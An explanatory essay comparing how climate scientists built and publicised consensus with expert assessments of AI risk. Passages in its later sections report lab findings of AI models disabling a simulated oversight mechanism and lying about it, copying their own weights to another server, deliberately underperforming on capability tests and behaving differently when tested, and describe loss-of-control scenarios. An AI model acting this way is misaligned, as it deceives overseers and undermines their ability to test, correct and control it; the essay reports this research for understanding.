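Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh tried to write an account that both sides could accept. They argue that AI safety belongs to the long history of making technology safe, alongside work on aircraft and medicines. They warn that tying it to existential risk could shut out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubt the extinction argument resist safety measures in general. Their review supports part of this by showing how much peer-reviewed work deals with ordinary faults. But they didn't ask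 researchers whether they felt shut out, or members of the public what they believed, so the three drawbacks remain plausible guesses.

Authors like Hendrycks had kept extinction out of their papers to avoid putting academics off. By 2025, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh thought people associated AI safety with extinction so strongly that academics were being put off anyway. Leaving extinction out of the papers had evidently not stopped the field from becoming known for it, perhaps because its leading figures spoke openly about it elsewhere and because leading researchers and executives signed a public statement about it in 2023.

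Critch and Krueger had proposed a different link between the fields in 2020. They thought that fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of survival once AI systems had enough influence over the world, just as a badly governed institution can endanger the public. Gleave also saw practical common ground. Preventing a language model from producing toxic text is a good test of whether anyone can align it, and both camps want independent audits before companies release new systems. They could campaign together for these audits without agreeing on which danger is worse, but an auditor with time for only one test would still have to choose between checking for bias and checking whether the system resists being switched off.

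## 1988–2024: how climate scientists established and publicised a consensus

Climate scientists agree about the cause of global warming far more closely than AI researchers agree about AI risk. "The climate consensus" can mean the evidence behind that agreement, the institution that assesses the evidence, or the campaign to tell the public that scientists agree. Any of these could exist without the others. The evidence would be just as strong if nobody had written a report on it, and a report can be sound even if few voters have heard of it.

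In the decades before 2009, surface temperatures rose by about 0.19°C per decade, satellites recorded rising seas, the ocean absorbed more heat and the Arctic lost summer ice. These measurements could have contradicted each other, but they all pointed to warming, and faulty thermometers couldn't explain the loss of ice. Together they show that the planet is warming, but they don't identify the cause. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the first official international assessment to attribute the warming definitively to people came out in 1995.

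### From outline to approved summary

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose design later influenced panels on AI, produced that assessment. According to Christensen (2022), governments set it up in 1988 to give policymakers regular assessments of what scientists know. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years it publishes one volume on the physical science, one on the effects of climate change and one on ways to limit it, followed by a synthesis.

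Governments are involved from the start. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a meeting of experts drafts an outline, and the member countries then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the panel, describes how some countries opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage, partly because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

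Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose from these names and may add other experts whose publications they know. They look for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and veterans, a balance of men and women, and at least one author from a developing country, normally two or more. The authors are volunteers. Hicks and Ward counted 209 lead authors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 physical-science volume of the Fifth Assessment.

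The authors work mainly from published research. Where scientists disagree and more than one view has significant support, the rules require the authors to identify those views and the arguments for them. Any interested expert can comment on the first draft. The authors then revise it and write a first version of the summary for policymakers, and experts and governments comment on both. Governments can comment again, in writing, on the final draft of the summary.

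The Sixth Assessment received 206,478 comments, according to a fact sheet by the IPCC (2024). The authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first two drafts. Review editors, who can't have written the material they oversee, make sure the authors take substantive comments seriously. The IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and replies along with the final report, so a critic who suspects the authors ignored an objection can look up their reply.

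IPCC authors also have to use fixed terms for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90, "virtually certain" at least 99, and "more likely than not" above 50. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how strong the evidence is and how far researchers agree. In 2007, for example, the IPCC judged it "likely" that intense tropical cyclones had become more active in some regions since 1970, but only "more likely than not" that people had contributed to the trend.

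In the most unusual part of the process, delegates from the member governments meet some of the authors and approve the summary line by line, by consensus. One author wrote in ECO Magazine that a summary is about 40 pages long and that delegates have five days to approve it, plus a reserve day that they often need. The sessions often run through the night, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* The authors decide whether a proposed change is scientifically correct, as Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy* explains. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary without debating each line.

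A government can't easily dispute the findings later, since its own delegates agreed to every sentence. But the procedure also gives each delegation a chance to weaken the text. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that during the approval of the Sixth Assessment's synthesis report, Finland tried to name fossil fuels in the summary as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line did not appear.

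The authors can veto a false statement that a delegate tries to insert, but the veto offers little protection against omissions, because leaving out a true sentence introduces no error for them to object to. An omission matters even if the point survives in a chapter, because few people read the chapters. *The Politics of Approval* observes that ministers' speeches and news coverage take their sentences from the summary.

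### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists may also soften their findings even when diplomats are not involved. Critics have often accused climate science of alarmism, so Brysse and colleagues compared earlier projections with what had happened since. They concluded that scientists tended to err toward understatement, and called this "erring on the side of least drama".

Sea level is one of their main examples. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer ice also shrank faster than any model in the 2007 assessment had simulated. No IPCC projection had yet included the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

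Although other errors were on the cautious side, the IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise. The temperature projections in the next three assessments, taken together, were roughly right.

Brysse and colleagues examined one cautious decision in detail. Before the 2007 assessment, scientists observed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models simulated. If the sheet disintegrated, sea level could rise by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. The scientists who wrote the assessment no longer trusted the models to predict how fast ice would flow into the sea. They could have used the models with warnings, offered several rough estimates, or presented their total as a probable minimum. Instead, they assumed that the flow would stay about the same, and projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Individual scientists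 soon published estimates of up to two metres.

The 2007 report explained what the range left out, but a town planner who used only the numbers would have designed a sea wall as though the ice could not speed up. Several of the report's authors told interviewers that they had made the best judgment possible with the information available. Brysse and colleagues conceded that this may well be right, although one of them, Michael Oppenheimer, had publicly criticised the decision to leave faster ice flow out of the range.

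Scientists also had reason to fear warning of a danger that then failed to appear. In February 1992, researchers at NASA warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. An editorial in the *Washington Times* accused them of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 the Arctic lost enough ozone to produce a hole comparable to some over Antarctica.

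Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, thought climate scientists had behaved similarly. He told Brysse's team that the scientists' best guesses for many future scenarios were worse than the ones the IPCC published. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC assessments, also thought each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He suggested that the industry's vilification of Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more careful.

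Brysse and colleagues attributed the bias mainly to scientific culture, in which researchers demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They had only a few projections to work with, all of them about quantities the public already cared about. They also acknowledged other explanations, such as that the climate changes in jumps and forecasts keep lagging behind.

The need for consensus could produce much of the same effect by itself. Suppose ten authors' estimates of the worst sea level rise that people should prepare for range from half a metre to two metres. All ten will sign a warning of half a metre, but perhaps only one will sign a warning of two. The published warning will then be milder than what most of them believe, even if none of them is timid.

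### What 97 percent is a percentage of

The IPCC writes for governments, and its summaries don't always work well for anyone else. In *A failure in communicating the impact of new findings*, rasmus (2013), a climate scientist who blogs under his first name, said he was disappointed by the Fifth Assessment's summary, more because of its presentation than its science. People who wanted to reach the public needed something shorter, and counts of how many scientists agreed gave them a single number.

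In an early count in 2004, Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science and one of Brysse's co-authors, analysed 928 papers on global climate change published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that rejected the view that people were warming the planet. Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* reports that 75 percent supported that view, so the remaining quarter neither supported nor rejected it. In 2009 Doran and Zimmermann surveyed Earth scientists and found that 97 percent of those actively publishing on climate thought human activity was significantly raising temperatures. Anderegg and colleagues also arrived at 97 percent, using public statements by climate scientists.

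The best-known figure comes from Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They collected 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011 that matched "global climate change" or "global warming", and rated each by whether it endorsed the view that people were causing the warming. As Cook and colleagues reported, 32.6 percent endorsed it, 0.7 percent rejected it, 0.3 percent were uncertain and 66.4 percent took no position. The famous 97.1 percent is the share of endorsements among the third of abstracts that took a position. The same ratings can produce very different headlines:

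| What is counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts endorsing human-caused warming | all abstracts | 32.6% |
| Abstracts endorsing human-caused warming | abstracts that took a position | 97.1% |
| Abstracts not rejecting human-caused warming | all abstracts | 99.3% |

The lowest figure is misleading because an abstract may not mention the cause of warming even when the scientist accepts the consensus. A biologist who studies how warmer springs affect nesting birds doesn't need to use a 200-word abstract to explain why the springs are warmer. The highest figure overstates agreement because it counts such abstracts as endorsements. Cook and colleagues tested their ratings by asking scientists to rate their own papers. The scientists rated fewer of the papers as neutral, and 97.2 percent of those they rated as taking a position endorsed the consensus.

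Later estimates run as high as 99.9 percent. Lynas and colleagues reported a consensus above 99 percent in 2021. They looked for sceptical papers and expressed agreement as a share of all publications, much as in the last row of the table. Their higher number therefore doesn't show that scientists had changed their minds since 2013.

The economist Richard Tol criticised the 2013 study's methods in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016). He objected that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters, had left many abstracts unaccounted for, and had not explained how it kept the ratings independent of each other. These are reasonable complaints about a study that depends on judgment, but only a very large error would change the result much. If the raters had wrongly classed two out of every three rejections as neutral, the consensus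 figure would fall only from 97 percent to about 93. Tol saw little reason to doubt that the consensus was correct.

All these studies measured agreement that people are causing global warming. A scientist can endorse that view and still expect moderate consequences or oppose a carbon tax. When other researchers asked IPCC authors whether climate change was a crisis, 88 percent said it was.

### Does the number persuade anyone?

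Cook's team counted papers so that it could publicise the result. On a conference poster, Cook and colleagues cited surveys from 2012 in which 57 percent of Americans disputed or didn't know that scientists agreed on human-caused warming. Cook told Scientific American that people who think scientists disagree will want to wait until the scientists have worked it out, whereas people who know that scientists agree will want something done. The paper has had about 1.45 million downloads on its publisher's website.

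Psychologists call a more precise version of this idea the gateway belief model. According to the model, a consensus message, which tells people what share of experts agree on a claim, first raises their estimate of that share. They then become more likely to believe that climate change is real and human-caused, and to worry about it, which makes them more willing to support public action. For example, a woman who thought scientists were split two to one might learn the real figure, come to accept that exhaust fumes are warming the planet, and later sign a petition for cleaner buses.

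Most of the experiments took place in the United States, and some found effects on support for public action, either directly or through the intermediate beliefs. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied how people think about risk, was sceptical. He argued that people tend to regard as experts those who agree with their own political or cultural group, so a consensus message may leave opponents unmoved. He also thought the statistics behind the model could mislead. People who believe that scientists agree also tend to favour climate policy, whatever message they have seen, so a model that includes this correlation may show an "indirect effect" on policy support even when people who read the message were no more supportive than those who didn't.

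*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) compared three randomly assigned groups, totalling 10,527 people on six continents. One group of 3,488 read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and another of 3,512 read a control message. The remaining 3,527 people read an updated message, which added that 88 percent agreed that climate change was a crisis.

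The table below gives the effects of the 97 percent message in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. The last column converts these into a comparison between the average reader of the message and the control group, assuming answers follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Effect (95% interval) | Share of control group below the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) | 68% |
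| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 51% |

If the message had no effect, the last column would show 50 percent. The message clearly corrected people's idea of what scientists think. It slightly changed their own beliefs and worry, and the researchers found weak evidence that it had no direct effect on support for public action. Earlier experiments had similar results. One meta-analysis found an effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus, and effects at most about a fifth as large on beliefs and worry. Another, which covered several kinds of climate message, found no effect on policy support.

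These results don't refute the gateway model. The effect on belief that people cause climate change was about a fifth as large as the effect on perceived consensus. If the effect on policy support were a fifth as large again, it would be 0.02, which matches the experiment's result. But distinguishing an effect that small from zero would require tens of thousands of people in each group. The researchers also noted that they had not measured everyone's beliefs beforehand, so they couldn't trace how a change in one belief led to a change in the next.

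Kahan's doubts about policy support look well founded, at least for a message that people read once. His worry about political opponents looks less justified, because the message did not backfire among right-leaning participants or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates slightly more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. Among people with the same starting estimate, however, those on the left moved more than those on the right, so politics still made some difference.

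The updated message worked no better than the simple one. Participants already guessed, on average, that 84 percent of scientists saw a crisis, so they learned little from hearing 88 percent. The researchers also suggested that 88 percent may not be high enough to convince people, because even a little apparent dissent among experts can weaken a message.

The participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited them through social media, and 68 percent had university degrees. Before reading anything, they estimated the consensus at 85 percent on average. The British sample's average was 89 percent, while another survey had found an average of 65 percent in the United Kingdom. People who know less have more to learn, so the message might have had a larger effect in a representative sample. The message is also short and easy to repeat, so even a small effect is worth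 having, though repetition should help less as people learn the number.

### Agreement and policy

Some critics think that counting agreement distracts from policy. They argue that each new count starts another argument about raters and denominators, and keeps attention on whether people are warming the planet instead of the harder question of what to do about it. A driver may accept the 97 percent figure and still vote against a petrol tax because he can't afford it. The 27-country experiment partly supports the critics, because people's beliefs changed but their support for action didn't. But it can't show that publicising the consensus took anything away from policy work, since nobody knows what the campaigners would have done instead. Cook's argument still applies to a voter who thinks scientists are divided, because that belief gives her a reason to reject every proposal, however fair.

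Agreement on the science may settle little between governments. For decades, governments have approved the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, and the panel's findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C. Yet in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth consecutive time to agree on when to publish the next reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, had left the panel in January.

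A Reuters report, *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), traces the dispute to the climate talks of November 2028, when governments are due to assess their progress towards the Paris goals. More than 30 countries wanted the latest science in time for those talks. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China wanted longer, arguing that scientists from poorer countries needed the extra time to contribute properly. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, suspected some countries of stalling. Russia's economy ministry replied that tying the reports to the negotiations would threaten the panel's independence.

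The meeting in Addis Ababa narrowed the choice to four timetables, and Bomzan (2026) reported in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that delegates would try again online from 1 to 3 December. A disagreement about which countries should cut emissions most underlies the argument about dates. India holds that countries which grew rich by burning fossil fuels should make the largest cuts, while some of those countries want India and China, now among the biggest emitters, to make ambitious cuts too. Both sides can hold these positions while accepting everything the IPCC has concluded about the cause of the warming.

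## 2018–2026: applying the climate model to AI

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who had won one of Musk's grants, suggested in 2018 that people worried about AI should learn from the campaign on climate change. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), he advised experts to work towards agreement on superintelligence, document it, and then publicize it.

Baum was thinking partly of organised efforts to spread doubt, which would be less persuasive if there were a known consensus. Tobacco companies had begun spreading falsehoods in the 1950s to avoid regulation, and fossil-fuel and chemical companies had copied them. He saw only hints of this among AI companies but expected the temptation to grow with their profits.

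Baum started with one clear falsehood from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the concept was "barely coherent". Baum cited a survey that had counted 45 such projects, and pointed out that there was one at Harvard, where Pinker taught.

Most disputes about superintelligence were not like this. Nick Bostrom feared that a dangerous machine would fool its testers before anyone noticed the danger, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected it to reveal the danger first. For any particular machine one of them must be wrong, so Baum counted one of the two views as misinformation, although he admitted that nobody knew which. He also suggested damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, for example with the message that Pinker was "unenlightened about AI", though he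 warned that this could backfire. If people had used the tactic against honest sceptics on an open question, the sceptics might have kept quiet, like the postdoc who hid his interest in AI safety. A later count of expert opinion would then have overstated how much experts agreed.

Baum also compared AI researchers to television weather forecasters. Viewers ask forecasters about the climate, although forecasters have studied the weather and, as a group, had been more sceptical about global warming than other Earth scientists. Similarly, most AI researchers had studied machines that do one kind of task. But climate scientists had decades of measurements to show the forecasters, while specialists in superintelligence still had mostly arguments in 2018.

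He acknowledged that experts agreed on very little, and proposed starting with easy points such as the existence of AGI projects. He hoped publicity would then help, because consensus messages had increased support for cutting emissions in experiments. The later test in 27 countries found no clear effect on support for public action.

Official bodies eventually adopted the first half of this programme, expert assessment. Baum may not have influenced them, since the IPCC was an obvious precedent.

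### A report that nobody signs

In November 2023, governments at an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio led both.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how its team of more than 30 writers works. Specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft goes to a panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers then make the changes they consider appropriate.

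The IPCC's member governments approve its summary line by line, but the AI report doesn't need government approval. Delegates therefore can't remove a true but unwelcome sentence, but their governments also haven't committed themselves to what the report says. Panel members give only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that its text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, or even of Bengio. The panel has nominees from 29 countries, including China but not the United States. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

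The contributors include people on both sides of the argument about extinction. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others don't, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect people to detect dangerous behaviour in time. The writers conclude that the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain and its severity potentially extreme. They list the lack of good estimates as a gap in the evidence, whereas IPCC authors can often attach a probability to an outcome.

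The conclusion of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed humanity losing control of AI among the worst possible outcomes, along with mass unemployment and terrorism. It added that its authors still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

The 2026 edition explains in more detail how people could lose control of AI. A system would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a position that gave it the opportunity. For example, a system with access to cloud computing might set up new machines and copy itself onto them, while a customer-service chatbot could not.

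Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the first two conditions in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In the same study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to a new server. Outside such experiments, the systems of the time could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers, and they lost track of long tasks. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that these systems posed no immediate risk of this kind.

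Bengio and colleagues also narrowed the report's scope. The first edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the second concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. They explained that other assessments, including one by the United Nations, would cover AI's broader effects. This division is reasonable, but it will not reassure ethics researchers who already thought speculative dangers were drawing attention from present ones.

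### What each document asks people to accept

The most famous expert statement on AI risk is one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published it in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

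Unlike FLI's 2015 open letter, the statement mentioned extinction, and it compared the risk to dangers that governments already spend heavily on. It didn't give a probability, explain how extinction might happen or propose a policy. A researcher who put the chance at 1 percent could therefore sign it, and so could an executive who planned to keep building more powerful systems.

The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for technical research on AI safety. Singapore's government convened scientists to agree on them in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The first edition divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a fourth area, helping society withstand failures and misuse, because prevention alone had not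 been enough.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition. They commented on successive drafts, in writing and in person, and the organisers kept the points of broad agreement. Contributors had to agree only that certain problems deserved research. For example, one priority is to design tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, which a company can support without conceding that its own models are dangerous.

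The United Nations panel is the closest in form to the IPCC. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* and The National. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, including agriculture, human rights, child safety and the management of AI itself.

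Maria Ressa, a journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that the members included only findings with broad scientific consensus. One of their warnings was that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

| Document | Who stands behind it | What they accept |
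|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction, 2023 | Individual signatories | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | The writing team | A summary of evidence that records disagreement about extinction |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Contributors, as individuals | Certain technical problems deserve research first |
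| UN panel's preliminary report, 2026 | 40 panel members | Findings with broad scientific support, including that reliable methods of control are lacking |

At the release of the UN panel's finding, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. People with very different estimates of the danger can agree with that. Climate scientists agree that climate change is happening and on what causes it, while the AI experts mostly agree that they can't rule out catastrophe. That may be enough to justify precautions, but a finance minister can't use it to work out how much to spend on them.

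These documents are also not independent confirmations of each other. Bengio signed the statement, chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and was on the Singapore steering committee. Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were also on that committee and advised on the safety report. The Singapore organisers based their draft partly on the safety report, and FLI, whose president Max Tegmark was on the committee, helped with the writing. The overlap is partly because a field's leading scientists often sit on several panels, but a minister who receives three reports may be getting the views of many of the same people in each.

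### Measuring a danger that hasn't arrived

Climate scientists could measure warming while it was happening, but nobody has observed what the safety report calls loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human control and there is no way of getting it back. The evidence consists of smaller failures, laboratory experiments and theory. As Baum pointed out, the core of climate science is fairly simple, because greenhouse gases trap heat. Nobody has an equally simple account of intelligence, so the theory behind AI risk is also harder to check.

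Laboratory evidence can mislead in either direction. A model told to reach a goal "at all costs" may switch off its monitor only because the instruction was emphatic. But people often give machines careless instructions, so behaviour that requires such an instruction is not necessarily rare.

Evidence from outside laboratories grew during 2026. In July the UN panel warned that there were no scientific guarantees that AI agents would follow instructions, and that cases of them failing to do so were accumulating, according to dpa-AFX. In the Singapore Consensus that month, Bengio and colleagues called behaviour that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. Critics can no longer describe the whole subject as speculation, but these observations still fall short of showing that a machine could defeat every attempt to stop it.

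Researchers also need measurements they all accept. One popular measure of progress is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would take. According to the safety report, that length has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. But unlike a rising sea, which floods houses, an increase in task length is not a danger in itself. An agent that can complete a day-long task alone might fix software or attack a hospital's computers, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them.

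Tests for dangerous behaviour can also affect what they measure, whereas satellite measurements of Arctic ice do not. Models increasingly produce different results when they can tell that they are being tested. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 model generated reasoning that considered whether to score badly on purpose so that people would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

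Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University describes a further difficulty in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). He argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it won't do, even under pressure. A success rate of 99.9 percent would be excellent for a translation program, but for a system that could cause an irreversible disaster, the remaining 0.1 percent of cases are the important ones. No finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose system might encounter, so agreement that it is safe will be harder to reach than agreement that the planet is warming.

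### Research outside the universities

Baum also noted that, unlike in climate change, the people who understand AI best often build it and have reason to resist restrictions on it. He compared this to leaving the study of tobacco and cancer to scientists who help grow tobacco. Some AI builders have been among the most vocal in warning of danger, but a company can also benefit from a reputation for taking danger seriously.

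The expert bodies have handled this conflict differently. The 2026 safety report lists no AI developer as a writer's employer, but its industry reviewers came from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Employees of those five companies contributed to the Singapore Consensus, as did people from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

An independent committee still has to rely on evidence that other people produce. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has moved from universities to AI companies and non-profits. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. David Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, said many researchers felt they had to work in industry to study such models. Some company employees, however, reported having little more access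 than academics.

Companies also decide what their employees may publish. A former OpenAI employee, whom Transformer quotes anonymously, described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided projects they thought the company would not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher said claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. These accounts come from former employees of one company and may not be typical. But if they are right, an expert panel that reads every published paper will miss the findings companies withheld.

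Non-profits avoid that pressure but depend on a small group of donors. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers and funders often know each other socially, and many live around San Francisco or in London. Transformer belongs to the circle it was criticising, since its main funder is also Coefficient Giving.

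In this circle, ideas can spread without much outside criticism. Transformer mentions a paper in which researchers compared work on scheming AI systems to studies of ape language about 50 years earlier, when enthusiastic scientists had read too much into what the animals did. The researchers noted that a small, overlapping group had written most of the papers on scheming. They wanted stricter experiments because they took the danger seriously.

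The IPCC works mainly from published research, which is usually peer-reviewed. AI safety has a peer-reviewed literature, but much of it concerns ordinary faults. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases for their review, they also followed references from 11 influential papers, because they expected the databases to miss important work that had not been peer-reviewed.

Researchers who skip formal publication usually do so for speed. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when companies keep releasing new models. Many researchers post papers online at once, and some publish first on Less Wrong or the related Alignment Forum. In 2023 Krueger found that safety researchers outside universities had three main reasons for not publishing in the usual places: the people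 they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy.

Peer review does not guarantee quality. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Independent checks are a better test of a result. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as about 28 percent. Navaie also coded the papers alone and was proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem. The measure counts against new work too, because other teams normally repeat an experiment after the original paper is published, too late for it to cite them. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations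 seriously, so the lack of cited checks was not simply due to carelessness.

AI risk became academically respectable at roughly the time when many researchers decided they could work without universities. Universities still study the subject, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that it had become very popular with students. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

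### A number for the public

The second half of Baum's plan was to publicise agreement once it existed. Climate campaigners could cite 97 percent agreement among climate scientists, but surveys of AI researchers show less consensus. About seven in ten want safety research prioritised more, while only about half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 percent or more.

A campaigner who combined the two and wrote that most experts are worried would be misleading people. The lower figure might not convince anyone either, since the 27-country study suggested that even 88 percent might be too low.

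Climate experiments can't settle how well an expert's endorsement would work for AI, because the public starts with different beliefs about AI than about climate. An experiment on AI would have to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the person making it. One group might read an argument for AI risk under Hinton's name, another the same argument without a name, and a third an unrelated text. If the first group became more worried than the second, his reputation would explain the difference. A fourth should read Hinton followed by Yann LeCun, who disagrees with him, because that is closer to what people find in the news. The researchers would also have to ask whether readers supported any particular law.

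### From reports to rules

Governments have used the reports mainly to inform international meetings. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword to the 2026 safety report, which was due to feature at a summit in India that month. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote another, in which he accepted that safety was a priority but stressed that poorer countries also needed fair access to data and computing power. Both ministers could support the same assessment while wanting different things from it, as governments do with the IPCC's assessments.

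The UN panel's report went to all 193 member states before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait, according to The National. But the panel found that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, The Standard reported. Their governments can read in the report that reliable methods of control are lacking, but they can't check whether a new model is dangerous.

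Governments face what the safety report calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in rules that don't work and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government can accept every finding and still do nothing. In 2025, according to the report, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. The report doesn't claim to have caused these changes.

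Some critics think governments already pay too much attention to future systems. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, and describes the taskforce's mandate as centred on extreme, hypothetical risks. The institute helps to run the safety report, but the report also covers fraud, jobs and chatbots that may harm lonely people. "Hypothetical" also fits less well now that testers have to deal with agents that disregard instructions.

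The Singapore Consensus includes a guide for policymakers that connects research to decisions they may face. For example, Bengio and colleagues recommend addressing loss of control through research on clear red lines for dangerous abilities and on ways for outside authorities to learn about powerful systems that companies use only internally, which could give regulators something to enforce. They also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. The contributors excluded policy research from their agreement, so they did not try to settle what those incentives should be.
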